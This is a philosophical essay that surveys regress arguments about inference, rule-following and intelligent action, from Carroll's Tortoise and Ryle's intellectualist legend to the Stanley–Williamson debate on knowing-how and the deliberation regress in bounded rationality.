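Wright compares inferring with ordinary action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and heads for the kitchen. Her desire and her belief fully explain what she does. She doesn't need to think that they give her a good reason to go, and a child or a clever dog can act for reasons without any idea of what a reason is. Nor is she *following* the principle that, unless something overrides it, people should do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If she regularly failed to act as this principle requires, though free to do so, we would have no basis for saying that she had those beliefs and desires. Wright thinks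 basic rules of inference have the same role. Luke doesn't need to accept modus tollens, even unconsciously, because reasoning in line with such rules is part of what it is to have beliefs.

Wright therefore denies that the ability to make basic inferences is a mere disposition. A thing can lack a disposition, as sand lacks the disposition to dissolve in water, but he thinks nothing can be a thinker without this ability. So the ability would not be something people have in addition to their beliefs.

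But a competence has to allow for mistakes. Some people regularly infer from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it didn't rain" that the streets aren't wet. Nobody needs to reason fallaciously like this to have beliefs, so Wright can't explain in the same way why it counts as inference. He can say that the premises are the person's actual reasons for the conclusion, but he admits that he has no account of what it is to act for particular reasons. Without one, saying that the rain is the woman's reason for believing that the streets are wet, and that having fun isn't the depressed man's reason for thinking of suffering, only restates the contrast between the two opening examples and doesn't explain it.

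In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies opposes the condition without relying on a regress. He argues that taking can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily get by inference, though he doesn't claim that taking is incoherent. Other philosophers argue by elimination that inference can be blind, on the grounds that accounts of taking fail whether they treat it as a belief or as some other attitude. This gives some reason to accept blind inference, but a successful account of taking would remove that reason.

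Dropping the condition also makes it harder to explain why it seems irrational to draw a conclusion from premises while denying that they support it. Suppose the woman says, "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they are wet." She sounds seriously irrational, much like someone who says that it is raining but that she doesn't believe it. In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil proposes that an account of inference should explain this, and argues that none of the three accounts does. This is a fair test, because if inferring requires no view about whether the premises support the conclusion, it isn't clear why she can't sensibly hold that they don't.

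### A disposition to find a step right

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, thinks Boghossian gave up on dispositions too quickly. On his account, to follow a rule is to act on a disposition both to do something and to find it right relative to that rule. Finding it right involves being open to correction, but needn't involve any special feeling. Someone who answers "54" when asked for nine sixes might check by subtracting 6 from 60, and would stop thinking the answer right if the check failed, whereas someone who picks 54 as a random number has nothing to check.

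The causes of an answer's seeming right may be unconscious, but Broome points out that this is true of everything we do. When you sign a letter, you don't control each movement of your fingers, but you are still the one signing. He also thinks his account satisfies the taking condition. If you are disposed to believe the conclusion when you believe the premises, and for this to seem right, you implicitly take the premises to support the conclusion, without first needing a separate belief that they do.

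Broome's treatment of mistakes is less convincing. He tentatively suggests that an answer is right relative to a rule if it would generally keep seeming right to you when you checked it. This makes an occasional slip a mistake. But Smith forgets to carry every time, so 28 may seem right to him however often he repeats the sum. Broome could say that Smith is correctly following an incorrect rule, but this leaves Kripke's problem of error unsolved. Broome says he needs only *some* difference between seeming right and being right. That is enough to distinguish reasoning from association, but it doesn't explain what a mistake is.

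His account also requires the step to seem right relative to one rule and not another, so a thinker must be able to tell her rules apart. He compares choosing a rule to choosing to run rather than walk, which you can do without planning each movement. The comparison fits someone who decides to use modus ponens, but Luke has made no such decision.

Still, Broome explains better than Boghossian or Wright how a competence could operate without deliberation and remain open to correction by it. The thinker doesn't have to approve her inference before she makes it, as long as she is ready to withdraw it afterwards. Some philosophers say that drawing the conclusion just *is* taking the premises to support it. This also removes the need for a prior step, but makes it hard to explain how she could draw the conclusion *because* she takes the premises to support it.

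### Feelings and sensitivity to evidence

Peacocke (2026), in *Deductive Inference and Mental Agency*, still defends the taking condition, and explains deduction by two new relations, one between the contents of thoughts and one between mental actions. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, doubts that replacing belief with a special attitude of the kind Peacocke proposes will avoid the regress. He argues that if an inference needs an attitude to support it, that attitude needs support too. This seems right if every step needs support, but a defender of the taking condition could say that only inferences do.

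Melis wants a form of taking that involves no attitude to a proposition, so that animals could have it. In a 2004 experiment he describes, great apes knew that one of two cups held food, but not which one. When they were shown that one cup was empty, many immediately chose the other without looking inside. Melis suggests that inferring like this depends on dispositions that serve to keep one's picture of the world accurate and coherent. The thinker experiences these dispositions as a feeling that a step is right or doubtful.

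Melis's evidence that such feelings can guide choices comes from another type of experiment. Subjects learn to classify patterns as dense or sparse, with a reward for correct answers and a time-out for wrong ones. Then they also get the option to skip to the next trial, which humans and other animals choose mainly in borderline cases. Melis explains this by a feeling of uncertainty, which they can have without thinking about their own thinking.

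Extending this from patterns to inferences is a conjecture. He notes that in studies of human reasoning, feelings of rightness tracked how plausible a conclusion was more closely than whether the argument was valid. The feeling is also the same whatever step it accompanies, so the depressed man's gloomy thought might feel right to him.

Melis's dispositions distinguish the two cases better. He adapts an example about Sam, who hates Real Madrid and infers from Barcelona's win that Real Madrid lost. The two teams had played each other that day, so this was a good reason, but Sam would have reached the same conclusion from almost any belief. Melis requires that a thinker wouldn't base a conclusion on her premises unless they reasonably supported it, and that she would give it up if she lost a premise and had no other grounds. The woman would stop believing that the streets were wet if she found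 out that she had only dreamt of the rain, whereas the depressed man would go on believing in the world's suffering if he found out that he wasn't having fun.

On this view, a competence for inference is a sensitivity to evidence, and a thinker can have it without being able to think about evidence. To allow for fallacious inferences, Melis counts premises as reasonably supporting a conclusion if they support it as far as the thinker "can in good conscience tell". If telling means judging that the premises support the conclusion, the original problem returns. If it means only that she responds to some arguments and not others, we need a way to identify which of her responses are mistakes.

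## Ryle's regress: whether intelligent action needs a prior thought

People can draw conclusions, play chess, cook, fish and tell jokes well or badly. A regress threatens any theory on which doing these things well requires thinking about them first. Ryle (1945) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, that this was the prevailing theory. On this theory, an action is intelligent only because the person also considers some truth or rule about how to do it. Ryle (1949) called this the intellectualist legend in *The Concept of Mind*.

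### A maxim that doesn't come to mind

Vera is playing a chess endgame and has a passed pawn, which is a pawn that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to the far end of the board, where it can become a queen. According to a well-known maxim, a rook belongs behind a passed pawn, where it supports the pawn and gains room as the pawn advances. Vera knows this maxim, has used it in other games, and would recite it at once if asked. Today it doesn't occur to her, and she puts the rook in front of the pawn, where it is in the way.

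Ryle's example is more extreme. A clever player tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays stupidly. A defender of the legend could answer that the opponent also has to consider the right maxim at the right moment, which would explain Vera's mistake too. But a poor player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it. Even if it came to him by luck, he might not see that it was the right one, or how to apply it.

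So considering a maxim is also something that people do well or badly. Vera might have thought of the advice to castle early, which is no use in an endgame. Ryle imagines a hero who is about to swim out to a drowning man and finds himself recalling a recipe. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An act is intelligent only if a prior act of considering a truth guides it.
2. Considering a truth is an act that people can perform intelligently or stupidly.
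3. Considering a truth makes a later act intelligent only if the person considers it intelligently.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of acts before starting one.
5. People sometimes act intelligently.

For Vera's move to be intelligent, she must first consider the maxim, and do so intelligently. Considering it is an act too, so she must first consider something else, such as a truth about which maxims matter in endgames. She must consider that intelligently as well, and so on without end, so she never moves her rook. Since people do act intelligently, Ryle rejects premise 1.

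Without premise 3, the series could stop after one step. Ryle defends the premise by comparing intelligence to borrowed money. Nobody can borrow money if nobody has any. Similarly, if every act got its intelligence from an earlier act, the intelligence would have no original source.

### Getting from the maxim to the move

Suppose the maxim does occur to Vera. It is about rooks and passed pawns in general, and it has exceptions: a rook sometimes does better beside the pawn. She still has to see that the maxim holds in this position and find the right square. If this means considering a further truth, such as "this isn't one of the exceptions", she has to apply that truth as well.

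Ryle presents this as a second regress. Anyone who thinks that considering and acting are entirely separate needs a go-between to connect them, and it has to both understand the maxim and move Vera's hand. But on that view, the go-between must have one part that considers, another that acts, and a third that connects those two. The third part then has to be divided in the same way.

Ryle thinks that Carroll's puzzle about the Tortoise has the same source. He replaces the Tortoise with a dull pupil who accepts every hypothetical but can't see that the conclusion follows. The pupil lacks the ability to move from acknowledging some facts to acknowledging others, so the teacher is wrong to look for a truth that the pupil has missed.

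Besson argues that this account of logical skill does little to stop Carroll's regress. Ryle removes the reason for adding more premises, but he doesn't explain how someone with the skill gets from the premises to the conclusion. Saying that such a person knows how to reason is close to saying that she reasons well. On Besson's own cognitive view of logical knowledge, the teacher could begin with easy examples and leave the rule until later. But someone could still see that a conclusion follows without drawing it, and Ryle had noticed something similar in his own behaviour. He often persuaded himself to smoke less while filling and lighting his pipe, and he took this to show that wise conduct can't consist solely in going through the right reasoning.

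### Skill and habit

Ryle thinks the legend rests on a misunderstanding of words like "cleverly" and "carefully". Doing something cleverly means doing one thing in a certain way, and it doesn't require a second, mental act. A clown who trips on purpose moves much as a clumsy man does, except that he has rehearsed the fall, does it at the right moment, and makes sure the children can see. Ryle says the audience admires this visible tumble and not a hidden performance in the clown's head.

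A single action often doesn't reveal whether someone has a skill. A boy who has never heard the rules of chess may move a knight correctly by accident. He knows how to play once he is disposed to make permitted moves, avoid forbidden ones and protest when his opponent breaks the rules. He may have this disposition even if he has forgotten how to state the rules or has never heard anyone state them.

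But some dispositions to get things right aren't skills. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but Ryle wouldn't call either intelligent. Drill produces habits, which people can exercise perfectly without using their intelligence. An army can drill recruits to march, but it has to teach them to read maps. A recruit who has learnt to read maps recognises and corrects his own mistakes, and goes on improving without a teacher.

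Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, emphasise that habit and skill differ in kind. Somebody acting from habit repeats what she did before, while somebody with a skill is ready for new situations. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables has barely begun to learn them. She has learnt them properly when she can also work out how many toes six people have. According to Bäckström and Gustafsson, Ryle also thought that people use the same skill to judge other people's performances as to perform. For example, someone who knows how to tie a clove-hitch can spot where a beginner's knot went wrong.

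If a coach had drilled Vera to put a rook behind every passed pawn, she would have got today's position right, but she would get every exception wrong without noticing. A strong player usually puts the rook behind the pawn and sometimes elsewhere, without reciting a maxim. Ryle accepts that strong players stop to plan, but he thinks that maxims are mainly for people who are still learning, and that experts who fall back on them are filling a gap in what they know how to do.

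Ryle says that a skilled person *applies* criteria and doesn't merely satisfy them. He means that she is ready to detect and correct her lapses, although "applies" could suggest the extra mental act he wanted to get rid of. Broome's later account of following a rule is similar, and neither explains what makes one change a correction and another a new mistake.

### Whether anyone believed the legend

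The regress is about acts, but Ryle also wanted to prove that knowing how to do something can't be defined in terms of knowing that something is true. Philosophers now use "intellectualism" for the opposite view, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. An intellectualist in this sense doesn't have to believe the legend. She could hold that Vera's knowledge of endgames consists entirely of truths about them, and that Vera uses these truths without considering them. To refute intellectualism with the regress, Ryle would need to add that people can't use their knowledge of a truth without considering it.

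Ryle didn't name anyone who believed the legend, and Suzanne Langer complained about this in her 1951 review of his book. Jason Stanley, in *Know How* (2011), finds the idea that people state a proposition to themselves before every intelligent action manifestly absurd, so by refuting it Ryle would have refuted only a straw man. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, answers this charge by looking at what philosophers and psychologists wrote before 1945, including books that Ryle owned.

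One of his examples is G. F. Stout, the editor to whom Carroll had written about the Tortoise. In an 1898 psychology textbook, Stout held that people, unlike animals, work out plans in their heads before carrying them out. Kremer admits that Stout made only the higher, human form of intelligence depend on such planning. Cook Wilson, another of Carroll's correspondents, held that certain principles exist implicitly in our minds and move us in particular thoughts and actions. Ryle dismissed appeals to implicit knowledge as a "shuffle", replying that a person could know the same principles explicitly and still act foolishly.

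Kremer's more general point is more persuasive. In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists, political scientists and philosophers argued about how far reason governs human behaviour, with some stressing deliberation and others instinct. Both sides tended to assume that an action comes from instinct or emotion, from automatic habit, or from explicit thought, which leaves out the skills Ryle described. So Ryle wasn't attacking a straw man, although few of the people Kremer discusses clearly held the legend in the exact form that the regress refutes.

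Bäckström and Gustafsson add that Stanley misquotes Ryle. Ryle accepts the everyday idea that a person acting intelligently is thinking what she is doing, but complains that champions of the legend misread this as a claim about two acts, a thought followed by a deed. In Stanley's version of the passage, Ryle appears to attack the everyday idea itself.

By 1948, Ian Gallie had raised a more serious objection, which Kremer reports. If the legend defines an intelligent act as one that depends on an intelligent act of thinking, it is circular and too silly to be worth refuting. If it is only a claim about practical acts, it needn't apply to thinking, and there is no regress. Premise 1 would then cover Vera's move but not her consideration of the maxim.

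Limiting the premise in this way stops the regress. But Vera's thought would then be intelligent without getting its intelligence from an earlier thought, and the defender of the legend would have to explain why her move can't be intelligent in the same way. Saying that the thought happens in her mind isn't enough, because that is also true of silly thoughts.

### Opening a door

According to Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, most philosophers working on the subject seem to think that Ryle's regress fails and that Carl Ginet basically showed this in 1975. Ginet's example was leaving a room. He turns the knob and pushes the door "quite automatically", using his knowledge that it opens that way without having to formulate this truth, either out loud or in his head.

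Stanley and Timothy Williamson used the example in 2001 in their criticism of Ryle. Löwenstein (2011), in *Knowledge-How, Linguistic Intellectualism, and Ryle's Return*, sets out the argument they attributed to him. In simpler words, its premises are:

1. Whoever does something employs knowledge of how to do it.
2. Whoever employs knowledge of a truth contemplates that truth.

Suppose that knowing how to do something is knowing a truth about it. When Vera moves her rook, she uses her knowledge of such a truth (premise 1) and therefore contemplates that truth (premise 2). But contemplating is also something she does, so she uses knowledge of how to contemplate that truth. This would be knowledge of a more complicated truth, which she must also contemplate, and so on. Nobody contemplates infinitely many truths, so knowing how can't be knowing a truth.

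Premise 1 is false as it stands, because people digest food and win fair lotteries without knowing how. Stanley and Williamson therefore limit the premise to intentional actions. The regress then continues only if contemplating a truth is intentional, as it is when Vera says the maxim to herself. But in this sense of "contemplate", premise 2 is false, because Ginet employs his knowledge of the door without saying anything to himself. If "contemplate" instead means whatever goes on in Ginet's mind as he reaches for the knob, premise 2 might be true, but such contemplating is no more intentional than digestion, so premise 1 doesn't apply to it. Stanley and Williamson conclude that no single reading makes both premises true.

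This is a good objection to the argument as they state it, and it shows that Ryle's conclusion about knowledge doesn't follow from his conclusion about action. But it doesn't support the legend, because Ginet leaves the room competently without first considering anything, as Ryle said people can.

Löwenstein points out that Stanley and Williamson leave out Ryle's second regress, the one about applying a truth. Ginet doesn't need to contemplate his knowledge, but he does need to apply it to this door and this knob. They could answer as before that applying a truth isn't an intentional action. Someone who walks intentionally, after all, doesn't intentionally contract each muscle. Löwenstein therefore proposes a version of the regress that doesn't mention intentions:

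1. Whoever does something correctly employs knowledge of how to do it.
2. Whoever employs knowledge of a truth applies that truth correctly.

If Vera's knowledge of how to place a rook is knowledge of a truth, she has to apply that truth correctly, and to do so she must know how to apply it. If that is also knowledge of a truth, she has to apply this second truth correctly, and so on. The regress arises whether or not she does any of this intentionally. Löwenstein thinks this version is also closer to what Ryle meant, because Ryle hardly ever wrote about intentions and constantly wrote about doing things well or badly.

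But digestion is a problem for this version as well, because a healthy person digests food correctly without knowing how to. Löwenstein's argument needs a kind of correctness that requires skill, and Stanley and Williamson can deny that applying a truth has that kind of correctness.

### Whether forgetting can be stupid

The dispute now depends on how to describe the moment when the maxim doesn't come to Vera's mind. In his 2011 book, Stanley says that automatic mechanisms bring people's knowledge to bear on what they are doing. Jerry Fodor had earlier made this type of reply to Ryle on behalf of cognitive science. As Weatherson quotes him, Stanley accepts that the mechanisms can do this well or badly but denies that they can do it intelligently or stupidly. If he is right, the regress stops because nothing intelligent has to guide the mechanisms.

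Weatherson disagrees. Nobody decides to forget a friend's birthday, but forgetting can be stupid, and people rightly blame each other for it. In another of his examples, Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Suzy knows that parties rarely go well when their colleague Jack is there, remembers that he is away in Ohio, and says yes. It was smart of her to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to worry about an alien invasion. Vera's lapse seems to be of the same kind, since overlooking the maxim was bad chess even though she didn't choose to overlook it.

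Weatherson points out that people can also decide intelligently or stupidly, so anyone who says they can be intelligent or stupid only in what they decide to do faces a form of the deliberation regress.

Stanley would have to say that Suzy's mind was merely working well. Weatherson sees no difference between that and intelligence, because he thinks intelligence just is the good operation of the cognitive system. That definition is too broad, since a person's visual system can detect edges very well without making her clever. But his examples are convincing without the definition.

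Even if thinking of the right thing can be intelligent, the regress starts again only if that intelligence must also come from knowledge that an earlier process applied. Stanley could say that deliberate moves are intelligent because of knowledge applied in this way, while selecting what to think about is intelligent in some other way. He would then be accepting that a person can show intelligence without first applying knowledge, which is most of what Ryle wanted to establish.

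Ellen Fridland objects that automatic mechanisms leave the skill in an action unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* raises a similar objection. If a hidden mechanism brings up the right truth at the right moment, we still don't know why it succeeds, and it is unclear why the explanation needs the truth at all. This objection is fair against anyone who offers stored truths as the whole explanation of skill, but it has less force against someone who expects psychologists to explain how the mechanism works, because their explanation needn't mention intelligence.

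### Knowing what is relevant

The selection that Stanley leaves to a mechanism is a large part of what makes some people cleverer than others. Weatherson retells a story in which Oscar Wilde said he wished he had made some witty remark, and the painter James Whistler answered, "You will, Oscar; you will." Whistler can't have gone through every possible reply and picked the best, even unconsciously, because there are infinitely many. He must have started from a short list, perhaps of only one reply, and coming up with a good list takes skill. In chess there are usually fewer than a hundred possible moves, so Vera could consider each in turn, but people normally depend on good moves occurring to them.

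An intellectualist might say that this skill is knowledge too. On this view, a strong player knows which considerations are relevant, and this knowledge guides her attention without her having to think of it first. Weatherson accepts that the view is coherent and avoids the regresses, so he argues against it with examples.

One of them is very like Vera's. Bob is working on a hard problem about functions on rational numbers. He knows, and would say if asked, that it often helps to turn such problems into problems about pairs of whole numbers, but the idea doesn't occur to him and he doesn't solve the problem. Alice has the opposite difficulty. She has spent a lot of money on video-conferencing equipment that doesn't work well, and she knows that this is no reason to keep it, but she can't stop thinking about the money. Both of them know what is relevant but lack the skill to attend to it.

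The obvious reply is that Vera and Bob don't really know these things. Ryle thought that people know a fact only if they can use it. His example is someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, can't say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle would say that this person no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. But Vera has used her maxim in other games. Weatherson agrees that knowledge is partly a disposition to use what one knows, but argues that someone can have this disposition if she uses what she knows often enough, even if she doesn't use it every time she should. The skill Vera lacked today is a disposition to think of the maxim in positions like this one. Lapses like hers are so common that it is hard to believe the knowledge and the skill are the same thing.

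Stanley also objects to Ryle's side that if something has to come between having knowledge and using it, then presumably something has to come between having a skill and using it. Weatherson answers that skills are dispositions, which need nothing in between. If a string is disposed to sound middle C when struck, striking it is enough to make it sound. This answer is correct, but it works equally well for knowledge if knowledge is also a disposition, and Weatherson concedes that knowledge could in theory stop the regress. He thinks that in practice it usually doesn't, because people face too many possible considerations to go through them all and need skill to pick out the ones that matter.

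### Crossing a stream

The regress can also arise without a separate act of selection. Suppose an action's intelligence must come entirely from an inner mental state, such as an intention, that specifies what to do. A man crossing a stream on stepping stones intends to get to the other side. He can do this well or badly, and his intelligence shows in which stones he uses, so he must have a more specific intention about the stones. He can also step on each stone well or badly, leaning a little to the left or landing on the ball of his foot, so he needs a still more specific intention. He can carry out any intention well or badly, however detailed it is, so he always needs another.

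This problem is hard to see in chess because the rules limit how finely a move can vary. Once Vera intends to move her rook to a particular square, it doesn't matter how she moves her hand. The man's steps vary much more finely, and it isn't plausible that he has an intention for each small adjustment of his balance. Even a finite series causes trouble if it extends further than people's intentions do.

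Stanley's reply to Ryle doesn't help here, because the argument never assumes that selecting a way to step is an intelligent act. A defender could say instead that unconscious processes controlling the man's muscles take over where his intentions stop, and that the intelligence of the action ends there too. This is consistent, but then the man's skill at crossing streams is mostly a fact about his muscles and nerves, for which he deserves credit only if he trained them. It seems more natural to say that he is using his intelligence *in* placing his feet. An intellectualist could agree, and add that in placing them the man shows knowledge that this is a way to cross.

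### Which claims survive

Weatherson distinguishes several things people might mean by saying that skill comes from knowledge. The strongest claim is that an intellectual skill simply is a piece of knowledge. Weaker claims are that knowledge always makes up the skill or always causes it, and the weakest are that it often makes up or causes the skill. He thinks that considerations like Ryle's refute only the strongest claim, though the argument against it relies more on Bob's case than on any regress.

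To test the weaker claims, Weatherson describes Ross, an economics student who has to work out in an exam how an earthquake would affect some markets. Ross quickly picks the right kind of model and starts solving it. But he falsely thinks that economic models work only because people are perfectly rational, so his belief that this model is relevant looks more like a lucky guess than knowledge. If choosing the model still showed skill, Ross has a skill without the matching knowledge. Weatherson admits that the case isn't conclusive, since Ross might know the model is relevant after all, or his skill might come from other things he knows.

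| Claim | Does the regress refute it? |
|---|---|
| Every intelligent act needs a prior, intelligent act of considering a truth. | Yes. |
| Every intelligent act needs a prior process that brings knowledge to bear. | Only if that process must also be intelligent, and for the same reason. |
| An intellectual skill is the same thing as a piece of knowledge. | No, but cases like Vera's and Bob's count against it. |
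| Knowledge of truths always makes up or causes an intellectual skill. | No. Ross may be a counterexample. |
| Knowledge of truths often makes up or causes an intellectual skill. | No, and it is probably true. |
| Knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. | No. |

Stanley and Williamson's main argument for the last claim is about language. If Hannah knows where to find a coin, there is some place where she knows she can find one. They say that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" is likewise true if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. Löwenstein objects, following Ian Rumfitt, that other languages don't fit this pattern. A French speaker says "il sait nager", literally "he knows to swim", with no word for "how". It would be odd if the nature of knowledge depended on which language people used to describe it.

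The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is sceptical of the whole dispute. A puppy that has learnt to sit on command knows how to sit when told to and knows that it should, which in ordinary talk mean the same thing. On this reading, Ryle gave the phrases technical senses, with "knowing that" meaning considering instructions in order to guide one's actions. If so, evidence about how people normally use "knows how" doesn't bear on his argument. This reading fits most of what he wrote about chess players and cooks. But Ryle also denied that knowing how could be a matter of possessing extra facts, whether or not anyone considers them, and his regress doesn't establish that.

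## What the four regresses share and where they differ

Ryle thought Carroll's puzzle had the same source as his own regress. Simchen sees the Tortoise as a sceptic about rules, which would put Carroll close to Kripke's Wittgenstein. The table compares the arguments of Carroll, Ryle and Kripke's Wittgenstein with the deliberation regress.

| | Deliberation regress | Carroll | Wittgenstein | Ryle |
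|---|---|---|---|---|
| What supposedly needs guidance | Making a decision | Drawing a conclusion | Applying a rule | Acting intelligently |
| What the guidance is | A decision about how to decide | A further premise | An interpretation | Considering a truth |
| Why it needs more of the same | It is a decision too | The reasoner still has to infer from it | People can apply it in different ways too | People can do it intelligently or stupidly |
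| Premise that most philosophers reject | Every decision needs an earlier one | Whatever permits an inference must be one of its premises | Grasping a rule always takes an interpretation | Every intelligent act needs an earlier act of considering a truth |
| What remains unexplained | When it is rational to stop | What relying on a rule consists in | What makes one application correct | How skilled people pick out what is relevant |

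### Never starting and never arriving

Each argument begins with something that often helps. People make better decisions when they have thought about how to decide, and they sometimes need a missing premise, an explanation of a sign or a timely maxim. The regress comes from requiring this help every time.

The four regresses don't all create the same problem. If every decision has to wait for an earlier one, even an agent that can do infinitely many things in a minute has no first decision to make. An agent that must consider a truth intelligently before it can do anything intelligently is stuck in the same way. The Tortoise can start. If it could also do infinitely many things in a minute, it would accept every hypothetical in the endless series in that time, but it still wouldn't have concluded Z. Attaching endless interpretations to "+2" would help the pupil just as little.

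For the Tortoise and the pupil, the guidance fails after one step, and the rest of the series only shows that repeating the step won't help. The same is true of Ryle's other regress, about getting from a maxim to a move. So the five premises of the general form fit the deliberation regress and Ryle's main argument well, but they fit Carroll's and Wittgenstein's arguments only loosely, since neither of those depends on whether the agent is finite.

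Bolzano had used an argument like Carroll's against a view about explanation. Suppose that the full reasons why something is true must include a proposition that links those reasons to it. That proposition is itself one of the reasons, so it needs linking too, and so on. Kappes (2024) answers in *Bolzano's Tortoise and a loophole for Achilles* that the linking proposition could refer to itself. Kappes also applies this idea to Carroll's dialogue, much as Simchen did with his self-citing conditionals. If this works, the list of premises can be finite, but somebody would still have to draw the conclusion from it.

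### Three strengths of the shared answer

The usual answer to all four arguments is that people at some point exercise a competence without prior guidance. This can mean at least three things:

- **The weak claim:** some acts do not follow a guiding act of the same kind.
- **The middle claim:** what the agent exercises in such an act is not knowledge of a truth.
- **The strong claim:** what the agent exercises neither has nor needs a justification.

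The deliberation regress and Ryle's regress establish the weak claim for anyone who accepts that people decide things and act intelligently. Carroll's and Wittgenstein's arguments establish closely related claims. Carroll's establishes that people draw some conclusions without a premise that licenses the step, and Wittgenstein's that people apply some rules without interpreting them.

None of the arguments establishes the middle claim without an extra premise. Ryle would need to add that people can use their knowledge of a truth only by considering it, and Ginet's door is a counterexample. Carroll's regress would need the assumption that a known truth can help a reasoner only as a premise. But on Pavese's account, someone who says "therefore" takes it for granted that the conclusion follows, and in a valid argument that is a truth, though not a premise. Wittgenstein's regress would need the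 assumption that knowing what a rule requires means having another expression of the rule in mind. But McDowell's walker knows that the signpost points left because she sees that it does. The deliberation regress has no bearing on the middle claim, because knowing that the train is leaving, for example, may well end someone's deliberation.

The case of Harry, who couldn't learn from a statement of the rule how to instantiate general claims, supports the middle claim better than any of the four regresses does. But what Harry lacks might still be knowledge of a truth, even if nobody can give him that knowledge by stating it.

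Anyone who accepts the middle claim also has to say what rules contribute. The philosophers Glüer and Wikforss deny that the content of our thoughts depends on norms such as "if I know that p, then I ought to believe that p". *Rules Regresses*, a paper on their argument, treats the argument as having the same form as one of Wittgenstein's, and quotes their name for the problem, a "dilemma of regress and idleness". Roughly, if thinkers must grasp a norm before it can guide them, a regress starts, and if they needn't, the norm seems to contribute nothing. *Rules Regresses* concludes that the situation is slightly more complicated. A similar choice arises for competences. If Jones's competence at adding includes a grasp of the rule for plus, we can ask what that grasp consists in, and if it doesn't, the rule may be only our description of what she does.

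Wittgenstein comes closest to the strong claim when he says that his reasons will give out and that he will then act without reasons. But someone who can't offer a further reason may still be justified. A similar regress arises for beliefs, because each belief seems to need another to justify it. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, coherentists that a belief is justified by belonging to a coherent set, and infinitists that an endless chain of reasons is harmless as long as nobody has to go through it. All three are theories of how beliefs are justified, so a regress alone doesn't show that they aren't.

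Carroll's regress doesn't establish the strong claim either, because what makes people draw a conclusion may differ from what makes them right to draw it. *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* ("Can logic move the mind?") connects Carroll's regress with a similar one about practical reasoning. It concludes that no norm of reasoning or conduct can move anyone by itself, and that only "the brute force of belief" can. But it still accepts that modus ponens has normative force.

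### Stopping at the wrong time

The deliberation regress counts against the strong claim, because people can stop deliberating too early or too late. Achilles loses nothing by leaving C out of his argument, but further deliberation often improves a decision, so an agent that stops may miss an improvement.

Nadia, a chess player, has forty seconds left for twenty moves, and will lose if her time runs out. On each turn she plays the first move that comes to mind, which takes a second. One of these moves loses her queen, and she would have seen why if she had thought for ten seconds. But if she thought that long about every move, she would run out of time after four. The next day she has forty *minutes* for twenty moves. She again plays the first move that comes to mind, and again loses her queen.

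Nadia's habit stopped the regress equally well on both days. On the first day it was a sensible habit that happened to lead her to lose a queen, and on the second it was a bad one. Saying that she exercises a disposition explains how she manages to move at all on either day, but it doesn't explain the difference between them. Calling the disposition a competence on the first day only records that we approve of it.

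Nadia could look for a move that is good enough and play the first one she finds, which economists call satisficing. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of a traveller who looks at hotel rooms one at a time and books the first that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, and has three stars and breakfast. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed satisficing as a way out of the deliberation regress. At some level, one decides to deliberate no further and acts. Thorstad agrees that people should sometimes do this, but points out that a solution to the regress has to justify doing so. Acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. The traveller also had to choose the limits of $150 and five miles somehow, and she could have deliberated about both.

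### A habit that suits its circumstances

Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* classifies Hanti Lin's account of what makes it rational to stop as a form of externalism based on adaptive rationality. On theories of adaptive rationality, whether a way of deciding is rational depends on how well it suits the circumstances where the agent uses it. Simple rules can do very well by this standard. They save effort, and in some environments they reliably beat more complicated rules even when effort doesn't count. The view is externalist because a habit can suit the circumstances whether or not the agent believes that it does.

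This separates Nadia's two days, because moving at once suits a player with two seconds per move but not one with two minutes. It also stops the regress, because Nadia doesn't need to work out that her habit suits the circumstances before she relies on it. If she did, she would have another decision to make first.

The main difficulty is specifying the circumstances. Nadia's habit works well in games where she is short of time, less well in those where her queen is also exposed, and terribly in the position where she lost the queen. All three descriptions are true of the same moment, and the habit is rational on some of them and irrational on others. A defender has to choose a description without relying on a prior view about whether she was right to move. Defenders of dispositions faced much the same problem in specifying the ideal conditions for adding.

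It also seems too generous to credit Nadia with rationality on the first day, since she would have moved just as fast with forty minutes left. We could instead assess a more complex disposition, the tendency to speed up as time runs short. A player with this tendency would have done the right thing on both days, but Nadia doesn't have it. This seems an improvement because it counts her success on the first day as luck. But we can describe the circumstances of this disposition in many ways too.

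### Assessing the habit and the move separately

Some economists have tried to solve the whole hierarchy of decisions at once. They start with a choice between actions, add the choice between ways of deliberating about it, then the choice between ways of choosing those, and so on, and look for an answer on which the series converges. According to Thorstad, some of these models need uncountably many levels. In one of them, a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the world is like. Nadia, for example, would have to play the same move whatever the position on the board.

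Thorstad's own solution is to stop looking for a single answer. An agent faces several separate problems, such as what to do and how to deliberate about it, and each has its own solution. We assess Nadia's move by comparing it with the other moves she could have made, and her deliberation by comparing it with other ways of deliberating, including how much time each one needs. She faces a problem at a given level only if she has options there that she can take as a rational agent. She may have such options at only the first few levels, and at a much higher level, such as the twelfth, the best thing to do is probably nothing.

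This lets us say that on the first day Nadia deliberated rationally but moved irrationally. Many theorists would disagree, because they follow the economist Herbert Simon in calling behaviour rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On their view, if it was rational for the traveller to satisfice, it was also rational for her to book the room she did, even if she had passed up a much better $100 room because it was six miles away. Thorstad objects that she would probably change her booking if someone told her about the better room.

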